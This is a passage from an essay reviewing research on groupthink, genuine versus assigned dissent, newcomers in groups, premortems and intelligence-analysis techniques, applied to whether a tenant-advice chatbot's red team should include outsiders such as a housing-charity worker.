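Newer historical evidence has also weakened the original cases. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy and Johnson both consulted outside experts more than Janis thought and relied more on their own reading of events than on the group's consensus.

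Robert Baron raised a different objection in 2005, arguing that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups and don't require Janis's conditions, which often don't even make the symptoms worse. He proposed instead that groupthink occurs when members identify with the group, the group has clear norms, and members lack confidence in their own judgment. If he is right, a mixed team can still fall into groupthink. The visitor from the housing charity may identify less with the project than its engineers do, but she may also feel less able to judge the software and so defer to them.

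Researchers have not settled whether the evidence supports groupthink theory. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) introduced a collection of papers that drew conflicting conclusions from the same evidence. Aldag and Fuller had found no study that tested the whole model, and none whose results all agreed with it. In The Psychologist in 2022, Aldag still thought that Janis's recommendations could help groups under stress, regardless of the support for the theory.

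### Which of Janis's conditions a same-project team meets

Janis's groups were choosing a course of action, whereas a red team is told to find fault. That instruction may partly protect it from groupthink. But members of a same-project team are reviewing decisions they helped make, and Janis regarded loyalty to earlier decisions as a key feature of it. The table compares the likely features of such a team with the evidence for each condition.

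| Feature of the team | Janis's condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members know and like one another | Cohesion | Found in good and bad decisions alike | No overall effect on decision quality; less self-censorship in three studies |
| Members have similar backgrounds and beliefs | Homogeneity | Among the best predictors in McCauley's eight decisions, but also found in the DeLorean jury | None in Esser's review |
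| Nobody from outside takes part | Insulation | As for homogeneity | One study, with mixed results |
| The head of the launch has made her preference known | Directive leadership | Among McCauley's best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
| The launch date is close | Stress | Little support | Some support, partly dependent on cohesion |

Friendship among colleagues, the feature people most readily associate with groupthink, is therefore a poor reason to expect less dissent from a same-project team. The leader's behaviour is a better reason, but it is separate from who is on the team. If the head of the launch opens the review by defending the English-only design, she may silence a visitor as well as her own engineers. She could also leave the room and let a team of insiders work without her.

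Homogeneity and insulation are the conditions for groupthink that a change of members could alter. A visitor from the housing charity would reduce the team's insulation more reliably than its homogeneity, because an outsider may have much the same background and ideology as the project's members. The direct evidence that this would help is a few historical cases and one study of student teams. Fulbright's speech shows that a group can listen to an outsider and then move on.

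## Laboratory experiments on uniform, familiar and mixed groups

Experimenters can compose groups as they like and give them all the same problem, which is impossible with a historical case such as the Bay of Pigs meetings. Some have varied whether members agree before they meet. Others have varied whether members know one another, or have added a newcomer to a group that had already started. A visitor to the chatbot's red team might disagree with its engineers, not know them, and join after they have started, so it matters which of these differences produced each experimental result.

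### Groups that disagree before they meet

Most of these experiments used students, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations in groups of three. In each group, either everyone favoured the same option beforehand or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information supporting the option it already favoured. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was important in explaining the effect, presumably because people who meet disagreement feel less sure that they have already found the answer.

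Groups that disagree might do better simply because someone in them is right. To separate this effect from that of disagreement itself, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet left out four of the best candidate's good points and four of each rival's bad ones, so the rivals looked better. The students noted their own choices before they met, and the experimenters used these choices to compose the groups. In a control condition, every member saw all the facts.

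| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Control: every member has all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Even when nobody had started with the right answer, divided groups chose the best candidate more often than uniform groups did (26% versus 7%). All the groups without full sheets had the same facts between them, so the divided groups' advantage did not come from having more information. However, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if one more uniform group had chosen the best candidate.

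The evidence that groups benefited from having a member who was right is stronger, but the experimenters couldn't randomly assign students to hold the correct opinion. They had to find students who already preferred the best candidate on incomplete evidence, and those students may also have been more careful readers.

Video recordings suggest that disagreement helped by leading groups to talk longer and bring up more facts. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in uniform groups. Four uniform groups said nothing about the best candidate's qualities. In one of these, the members told each other their preferences, found that they agreed and stopped. In groups with a lone dissenter, the dissenter and the other two members did not differ measurably in how many facts they brought up, so the whole group seems to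 have changed its behaviour.

Earlier attempts to create disagreement had given mixed results. In their 1985 experiment, Stasser and Titus gave two members of each group facts that favoured one wrong candidate and the other two members facts that favoured another. Only 12% of these groups found the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups whose members all had facts favouring the same wrong one. Brodbeck and colleagues later calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups had started with the pattern of opinions that Stasser and Titus intended. In Brodbeck and colleagues' 2002 experiment, half the groups with three different opinions found the best candidate, compared with 5% of those with a lone dissenter. There were three candidates, so a group with three different opinions always included someone who was right.

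For the chatbot, these results suggest that a team whose members disagree about the launch might discover the problem with English even if none of them had thought of it beforehand. The useful difference was one of opinion, so it could come from an engineer on the project who doubts the plan, but not from a visitor from another company who thinks the plan is excellent. The experiments also provide little evidence about a single dissenter on a larger team, because one person in three is a large minority and might have more influence than one in eight.

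When people are defending an earlier choice, disagreement alone may not prevent escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a losing course of action or putting more into it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Escalation fell when group members started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate. This task resembles the position of a same-project team more closely than choosing a pilot does, because the team has to review decisions its members have already made. The result suggests that an outsider's doubts might need a procedure that makes the team discuss them.

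### Genuine and assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, argues that dissent loses much of its benefit when someone has been asked to provide it. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In the first, which she ran in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and thought they were discussing by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, but the experimenters had written every message they saw. Each participant favoured a low sum, under $150,000, and was told that two of the others agreed. The third appeared either to agree as well, to argue sincerely for a high sum, or to make the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

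The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter.

The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when people know what she really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to believe it. An accomplice typed the same script in every condition during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative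 ones, than any kind of devil's advocacy. Even the advocate known to believe her assigned position did no better than the other two.

Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. The advocate's laziness cannot explain the results, since the scripts were identical, but it may make matters worse outside the laboratory. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that devil's advocates often fail to press their case because they have little to gain by winning.

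A later experiment appears to contradict Nemeth. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but their members reported more personal friction. The groups worked on a murder mystery by Stasser in which each member has different clues. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, the researchers asked one member of each devil's advocate group to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently.

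Much of the contradiction arises because the experiments made different comparisons. Nemeth mainly compared assigned dissent with genuine dissent, while Waddell and colleagues compared assigned dissent with none. A devil's advocate could be better than no dissenter and still worse than a genuine one. Other research supports both parts of this ranking. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, who concluded that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who weren't. The 2002 experiment with employees and managers included both assigned and genuine dissent in live groups, and genuine dissent worked better.

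The tasks may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Nemeth's devil's advocate argued for a fixed position, and the other participants had no missing clues to draw out. In the murder mystery, a member who asks "How do we know he was at home?" may prompt someone else to produce a clue, whether or not the questioner believes the suspect is guilty. Roberto and his colleagues did not observe what their advocates did, so this is only a plausible explanation. In other research, though, Roberto found that devil's advocates were more effective when they encouraged people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones.

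The choice of measure matters too, because a method can improve one outcome without improving another. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that people produced on their own after the discussion, while Waddell and colleagues judged the group's decision. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, had each member of a three-person group argue for one candidate and against the other two. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report that this brought out more facts that only one member knew, but did not improve the decision. Bringing out more facts would still help a red team, whose job is to list problems.

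In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated, unstructured planning problem. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Because every group used some form of assigned dissent, the experiment doesn't show how either method compares with free discussion or a sincere dissenter.

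Nemeth's results are a problem for red teams in general, because their members have all been told to find fault. The head of the launch could dismiss the charity worker's doubts by saying that she was brought in to have doubts. The same would apply to an engineer on a same-project team, so this does not favour either kind of team. But the engineer might find it easier to prove that her doubts are sincere, since she has little reason to criticise her own work unless she means it.

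### Acquaintances, strangers and newcomers

Members of a same-project team know one another, whether or not they agree. In 1996, Gruenfeld, Mannix, Williams and Neale tested the effect of acquaintance on groups of three, using the same murder mystery. When members had different clues, groups that included acquaintances did better than groups of strangers. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. Gruenfeld and colleagues attributed this to strangers' tendency to aggregate their individual contributions, whereas acquaintances tended to pool their information.

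This pattern suggests that familiarity helps red teams combine facts held by different members. If one engineer knows about Portuguese messages in the trial logs and another knows that the support staff speak only English, colleagues may be quicker than strangers to put the two facts together. Strangers may do better when everyone has seen the same documents and the group must judge them afresh. The groups with a single stranger are the closest match to a mixed team. They did well when clues were divided, which is evidence against the worry that one stranger stops colleagues from talking.

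Even a trivial similarity may help people work together. *The Name-Letter-Effect in Groups* compared 54 student groups working on the murder mystery. Half of the groups included two members whose first names began with the same letter, and the paper reports that sharing initials improved the quality of group work. It is surprising that such a slight cue would lead to better decisions, so the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

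Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale gave a problem to groups of members of American student fraternities and sororities, social clubs with strong loyalties. After about five minutes, a newcomer joined each group, either from the same club or from a different one. Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) reports that groups with a newcomer from a different club solved the problem more often, even though their members thought they had worked together less effectively.

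Phillips attributed the improvement to the existing members. The newcomers from other clubs did not bring better information, ask harder questions or hold out longer for their views. A member who agreed with an outsider worried about being associated with her, so he took more trouble to explain his reasons to his friends. The rest of the group also worked harder to resolve the awkwardness. On a red team, an engineer who shared the charity worker's doubts might likewise feel obliged to set out the evidence for them. But he might also keep quiet to avoid the association, especially if he would have to go on working with the others after she left.

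Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West found that groups made poor use of what newcomers knew. Their experiment was published in *Communications Psychology* in June 2026, and the news site Silicon Canals described it in detail. Two people chatted by text for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot while a third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. All three then had ten minutes to choose a pilot from four applicants. The facts they all had made the best applicant look like the worst, but one person had extra facts that showed otherwise. Teams chose the best applicant 28.7% of the time when one of the original pair had these extra facts, but only 15% of the time when the newcomer had them.

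The researchers analysed 370 teams, after dropping 73 because of lost connections, silent members or suspicions about the experiment. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the result needs confirmation. They also told participants that their scores on a fake test of insight into people were high or low. Teams succeeded 23.5% of the time when a supposedly high scorer had the crucial facts and 16% when a supposedly low scorer did, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore does not show whether a manager could solve the problem by announcing that the visitor is an expert.

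The two newcomer experiments suggest that an outsider may improve a group's thinking without getting her own information across. Neither shows whether adding a newcomer is better or worse than leaving the group alone, because every group in both experiments had one. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* included groups without newcomers. Its participants played a game that rewarded them for coordinating their choices, and those in groups with newcomers coordinated less efficiently and trusted one another less. Coordination is not the purpose of a red team, but the lower trust fits the concern that people speak less freely around a stranger.

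### Opinion, acquaintance and background

Researchers have often used people's visible characteristics to infer what they know or think. Phillips and Loyd criticise this practice and distinguish differences in background from differences in information and opinion. The 2006 pilot experiment varied opinion while the pool of facts stayed the same. Gruenfeld and colleagues varied whether group members knew each other and, separately, how the clues were distributed. Phlegar and colleagues varied who had the crucial facts but kept the same mix of old and new members in every team.

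The fraternity and sorority experiment reported in *The Pain is Worth the Gain* independently varied whether a newcomer belonged to the same social group as the others and how far the newcomer agreed with them. Existing members who agreed with a newcomer from their own club felt reassured, yet performed worse than members who disagreed with that newcomer. A difference in social background therefore seems to have had an effect beyond any difference in opinion. If so, a visitor who likes the launch plan might still make the engineers examine it more carefully, even though she has no objections of her own.

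Differences in background may also affect what people do before they meet. Loyd et al. (2013) argue that people who expect to work with someone from a different social category focus less on getting along and so think about the task more thoroughly beforehand. They tested parts of this explanation in three experiments. A red team could test it with the private lists described earlier. If the engineers list more doubtful assumptions when they know an outsider is coming, that would suggest that expecting her improves their preparation.

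### Facts that a group hears but does not use

The largest summary of hidden-profile research is Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, cites their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. Nicholson and colleagues report that decision quality correlated strongly with how many of the divided facts the group brought out (r = 0.56) and less strongly with the share of the discussion those facts took up (r = 0.25). These correlations do not prove that mentioning more facts causes better decisions, but they suggest that a red team should worry more about whether an objection comes up than about how long people discuss it.

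Group members may hear a fact and still discount it, because people judge new information partly by whether it supports what they already prefer. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate by Faulmüller and colleagues that this bias would lead almost half of groups to choose wrongly even if every member heard all the facts. A red team can partly avoid this problem by recording each objection before anyone judges it. The charity worker's evidence can then go into the report even if the chatbot's engineers find it unconvincing.

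Groups also do better when members exchange facts before opinions. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 40% of groups that discussed the facts first found the best answer, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir found that groups with a norm of critical thinking did better than groups with a norm of consensus. If a red team already has a norm of critical thinking, an outsider may add less to it than to an ordinary committee. A comparison of same-project and mixed teams would therefore need to give both the same instructions to be critical.

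Research since 2020 has not settled the effect of acquaintance. Phlegar and colleagues studied a bond only five minutes old. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, a meta-analysis of nine hidden-profile experiments by its own authors, compared men and women rather than friends and strangers.

### How far the groups resemble a red team

Laboratory groups work quickly and have little invested in their first opinions. In the 2006 experiment, students had 25 minutes to study the candidates before meeting as a group, and the whole session lasted about 100 minutes. An engineer who has defended the English-only design for a year should be harder to persuade than a student, so the experiments may exaggerate how much a group benefits from hearing one dissenter.

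Participants also had nothing to fear from contradicting one another. A student who disagrees with two others about an imaginary pilot will not need their help next week or have them assess her work. If project members stay silent to protect their careers, these experiments would miss much of the difference between an engineer on the project and an outsider who reports to someone else. This limitation biases the results in the opposite direction, making outsiders look less useful than they might be. The employees and managers in the 2002 experiment were more like a real red team, but the experimenters grouped them by opinion rather than by whether they had worked on the same project.

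The pilot and murder-mystery tasks had correct answers. In 2006 the experimenters told each group that one candidate was clearly the best, and promised a chance to win music vouchers to groups that identified him. Knowing that a right answer exists gives people a reason to keep looking. A red team may never learn whether its worries about tenants were justified, and can stop whenever its members feel they have done enough.

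A red team produces a list rather than a single decision, so the share of facts that a group mentions is a better guide to how a red team would perform than the share of groups that choose correctly. But the experimenters had written those facts on the participants' sheets, so participants did not have to notice a project's unstated assumptions, as a red team must.

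## Structured analytic techniques: whether a procedure can replace an outsider

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes people set out their reasoning so that others can challenge it. Intelligence agencies use these techniques to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit, and a 2004 law required US agencies to adopt them. They may also appeal to AI developers, because a procedure can take as little as an hour, while an outsider needs a contract, a briefing and access to confidential material. A good procedure could plausibly get people to voice doubts they already have, but it is much less clear that it could make up for knowledge that nobody on the team has.

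### Four techniques and who takes part

In a key assumptions check, analysts start from a conclusion and identify what must be true for it to hold. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that relied on one. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they did not know, worked out what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on that assumption. People who already work on a subject can carry out all of these steps without outside help.

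In devil's advocacy, someone argues against a view that the rest of the group holds. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual from 2009, describes this as building the best possible case for an alternative explanation. According to Knowt's *Analytic Techniques Review*, a set of study notes, the advocate sets out the main judgement with its assumptions and evidence, picks the assumptions that look weakest, including unstated ones, and checks whether the information behind them is doubtful, deceptive or incomplete. The advocate can be a colleague or an outsider and need not believe the case, although sincere dissenters were more effective in laboratory studies.

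In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups develop rival conclusions and then compare or debate them. A manager can divide one office into two teams or ask outside experts to form the second team.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues devised the premortem for project teams. An ordinary critique asks what might go wrong, whereas a premortem, according to Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), assumes that the project has already failed and asks what did go wrong. Collins, in *The premortem*, lists Klein's steps:

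1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out because of politeness or office politics.
4. The members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

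*The Pre-Mortem*, which the US National Weather Service adapted from an earlier book by Klein, adds that the team must be familiar with the plan before starting. Project members already are, but an outsider would need a briefing.

### Checking whether the chatbot is ready

Suppose the launch team claims that its chatbot for tenants is ready for release because it gave a forbidden answer to fewer than 1% of 2,000 hostile prompts. A red team made up of the launch team's own engineers and managers then does a key assumptions check. The table is a guess at how far they would get.

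| Assumption | What the team would probably do | What it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants will use the version that the engineers tested | Discover that someone has since changed the safety filter, and repeat the tests | Nothing important |
| The chatbot's legal answers are correct | Ask whether this has stopped being true, and learn that a lawyer checked them before a change in the law | Nothing important, once the lawyer has checked them again |
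| The hostile prompts resemble those of real users | Rate this as uncertain and write 500 more prompts | The fact that the same engineers wrote the new prompts |
| A refusal to answer does no harm | Treat it as part of the definition of a safe answer | What happens to a tenant who faces eviction tomorrow and gets no answer |
| Tenants will write in English | Fail to list it | The whole assumption |

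The check was worthwhile in the first two cases. One team member knew about the new filter and another knew when the lawyer had done her work, but neither had connected what they knew to the claim about readiness. In the third case, the team identified a real doubt but relied on the same people to resolve it.

The last two cases show the limits of the technique. It would be useful to ask "What if this is wrong?" about the English-only tests, but the team asks it only about assumptions it has written down. A checklist with the heading "users' languages" would help, but somebody has to think of the heading first, perhaps an outsider on an earlier project or a team that learned from a failure. A procedure can pass on a past outsider's insight, as long as the new project has the same blind spot as the old one.

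Even a listed assumption may go unchallenged. Artner and colleagues at RAND noticed that many papers by the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternatives to them. One Council memo depended on an assumption that the researchers thought was open to challenge.

### Devil's advocacy after the October 1973 war

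Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, the US intelligence agencies had jointly reported that a major war was unlikely. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before, accepted that the agencies had failed more in interpreting facts than in collecting them. He told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies needed to make challenging their consensus an automatic part of their work.

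In December, Colby's staff recommended creating a way to challenge analysts from outside the intelligence agencies, though they expected disagreement over the details. They argued that long exposure to confrontations had dulled the analysts' reactions and that colleagues were reinforcing one another's views.

A study completed in November 1974 asked current and former managers, and the senior officers who oversaw intelligence estimates, whether such a scheme was feasible. Most opposed a formal one. They thought analysts and their supervisors should challenge a paper while drafting it. Some objected that a devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew he was playing a role. Others asked what a policymaker should do with a dissenting view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. The study set out options ranging from an occasional consultant to a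 large new office, and observed that managers tended to favour the options least likely to have a real impact.

Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought a challenger's perspective mattered more than how much he knew. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions, feel bound by their consensus or read all the current reporting. George Carver, who supervised the officers overseeing the estimates, replied that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it was rash to assume they always are. He thought his officers could ensure a proper debate.

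The proposal that reached Colby in February 1975 was closer to Carver's position. Carver's office would appoint a senior officer from within the intelligence community as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Colby seems never to have acted on the proposal.

Within fourteen months, a plan for an outside challenge was reduced to an occasional inside one and then lapsed. Because the scheme never started, we can't tell from it how well an inside advocate would have worked. It does suggest that people whose work is about to be challenged will try to shape the procedure. If the head of the chatbot launch can choose how her project is reviewed, she may sincerely prefer a key assumptions check by her own engineers to a visit from the housing charity.

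### Team B: outsiders who agreed with one another

Outsiders were allowed to challenge the agencies in 1976 because of political pressure, not because of the failure of 1973. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, thought official estimates understated the Soviet threat. In August 1975, a board of outside advisers to the president asked for a competing analysis. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

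Three pairs of teams dealt with Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The A teams were government analysts already updating the official estimate of Soviet forces. Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the members of the B teams.

The B teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. "Team B" now usually means the third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The organisers chose its members for holding a darker view of Soviet intentions than the one in the official estimate. The team wrote a long polemic against the A team's analysts. The polemic soon leaked and became part of the public campaign against détente.

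Pipes's team succeeded if the aim was only to raise dissenting assumptions, because its members sincerely disputed the premises of the official estimate. But outsiders who resemble one another share blind spots, just as insiders do. The team's members had been recruited for a view they shared, so none of them was likely to question it.

The Team A/Team B exercise also set two groups against each other instead of mixing them. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who developed several structured techniques, remembered it as a "predictable failure" and warfare between long-standing adversaries. He regretted that the agencies still used its name for a kind of structured debate he considered useful.

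The two quieter B teams are a reason not to blame outsiders in general. They had narrower, more technical questions and perhaps more even-tempered members, so nobody can say which difference mattered. A panel made up entirely of campaigners against automated legal advice would certainly challenge the chatbot's launch plan, but it might never ask whether the tenants who used the chatbot would otherwise have got any advice. A campaigner working with two of the engineers would be more likely to have to answer that question.

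When one office supplies both teams, it can be hard to tell whether their disagreement is real. Artner and colleagues read a CIA paper based on a Team A/Team B exercise and could not tell whether the analysts disagreed or had just divided up the arguments.

### What premortems bring out

Klein's own examples involve facts that someone on the project already knew. On a military project to build software for planning air campaigns, a member who had been silent until the premortem said the algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a premortem revealed that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. Klein chose these cases to illustrate his method, so they can't show how often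 it works.

People can keep such things to themselves even without a frightening boss. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein let his audience study the workshop's agenda and then asked for comments on the plan, but nobody said anything. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

Klein's article supports the technique with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He reports that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out that participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons.

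Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of several methods. Students who held a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. But their confidence also rose more than the other students' did once they had thought of solutions. Confidence is a poor measure of dissent, because people can feel less sure of a plan without naming anything wrong with it. They may also regain confidence by fixing a few small problems without addressing the plan's main premise.

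*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested the technique on a university's plan to require new email passwords after a security breach. In an experiment with 53 students, a premortem reduced confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between individual and group premortems, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

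Gallop and colleagues assessed the risks that people found, which is much closer to what a red team does. In their 2016 experiment, as Collins describes it, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method a team had used scored the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise.

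This is the best evidence that a procedure can help a team see more without changing its members. It is limited as evidence about same-project teams, because the participants were judging someone else's torpedo and had no year of work to defend. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison, since groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, some of their advantage may have come simply from writing private lists first.

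Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied people who did have their own work to defend. Ten teams, with a total of 68 members, held premortems early in a year-long game development project. Teams averaged 17.8 different reasons why their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Common reasons included the game's complexity, such as too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

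Colleagues can evidently criticise their own project at length when a procedure requires it. There were no mixed teams for comparison, so it is unclear what an outsider would have added to the lists. The teams' reluctance to simplify their games is a separate problem, because they had already recorded the objection themselves. An outsider might have pressed them to act on it, but a manager with a deadline might have done the same.

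Practitioners report good results from premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 of them from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited them with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, recommend the technique for national security strategy. Miller, who led an external red team that reviewed US military concepts from 2002 to 2007, recalls that the premortem taught the team and its sponsors something new in each of about two dozen reviews. These are users' opinions of their own method, and Miller's team had both the procedure and the outsiders, so one cannot tell from its record which mattered.

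Miller and Rosenblum also warn that news of a premortem may leak, or that participants may use it to water down a strategy. They therefore held theirs quietly, among people they trusted, and kept no written record. This probably made people more candid, but a red team that did the same would exclude most outsiders and leave later reviewers no record of objections to build on.

### How well other techniques have done in tests

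Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence publications from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of a structured technique in 18: 6 of the 29 CIA assessments, 4 of the 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and 8 of the 20 other papers by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Publications that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Most of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

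The result is partly true by definition, because ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, a technique that consists of describing several possible futures. Only one centred on a key assumptions check, and only one on a Team A/Team B exercise. The analysts also chose their own methods, so those who used a technique may already have been more open to alternatives. The researchers did not check whether any publication turned out to be right, and they presented the review as a pilot for a larger study.

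Stephen Coulthart evaluated 12 techniques in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and in a 2017 article based on it. He surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency and found that a third never used the techniques. Trained analysts were more likely to use them, but analysts under time pressure were not measurably less likely to. He also reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the analysis of competing hypotheses. In the last of these, analysts list several explanations, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

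Coulthart's review also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, while working face to face makes people less creative. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the finding about face-to-face work. The two findings suggest that red team members should write separately and then argue, which is roughly the order of a premortem.

His favourable verdict on competing hypotheses has not held up. Artner and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which the technique, though designed for intelligence professionals, reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among participants with no background in intelligence. In a later study, British intelligence analysts who were told to use it on a probability problem did no better than colleagues who used their own methods, and in some respects did worse. By 2023, published research supported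 brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not competing hypotheses, although the support for brainstorming depends on what it is compared with.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two more general criticisms in 2018. The first is that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that lowers confidence helps people who are overconfident but does harm if they are already underconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes had examined more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that they were, on the whole, underconfident. This is a reason to be cautious about the premortem experiments that counted a loss of confidence as success. The criticism matters less for a red team that only lists doubtful assumptions, as long as someone later checks whether the doubts are justified.

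The second criticism is that a procedure with many steps can add noise at each of them. Noise means random differences between people's judgements of the same thing, or between one person's judgements of it on different days. One engineer might call the assumption about hostile prompts "supported" and another "unsupported" because they understand the word differently. The finished table would look rigorous without showing this difference. A developer could check for noise by having two similar teams follow the procedure separately and seeing how far their lists agree.

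Heuer, who had developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, preferred common sense to such tests. He wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not replicate exactly how intelligence agencies use his technique. Few experiments could meet this standard, so applying it would mean ignoring most evidence against a technique even if the technique were bad. Artner and colleagues make the better objection that most experiments tested people working alone. These techniques are supposed to help groups, which is a reason to test groups.

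Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends the techniques on different grounds. He argues that they are valuable mainly because they leave a record of the reasoning that others can inspect, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. This defence suits red teams well, since their job is to expose assumptions rather than to predict events. But a record exposes an assumption only to a reader who does not share it. If the head of the launch is the only person who reads the engineers' table, she is no more likely than they are to notice that it omits language.

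RAND has since turned to combining the techniques with forecasting. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that a closer fit between the two would improve analysts' judgements about the future. People can also check a forecast later. If the chatbot team had to predict what share of messages would arrive in languages other than English, a week's trial would show how accurate the prediction was, but someone would still have to think of asking for it.

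### Which techniques help a team without outsiders

The premortem is the most promising of the four for a same-project team. Members write in private, the leader has given them permission to be pessimistic, and the project manager has to name a cause of failure first. These steps should help an engineer who has doubts but does not want to seem disloyal. They help much less when every member believes that tenants write in English. Imagining a disaster may lead one of them to think of a tenant who cannot understand the chatbot, but the procedure does not ensure this.

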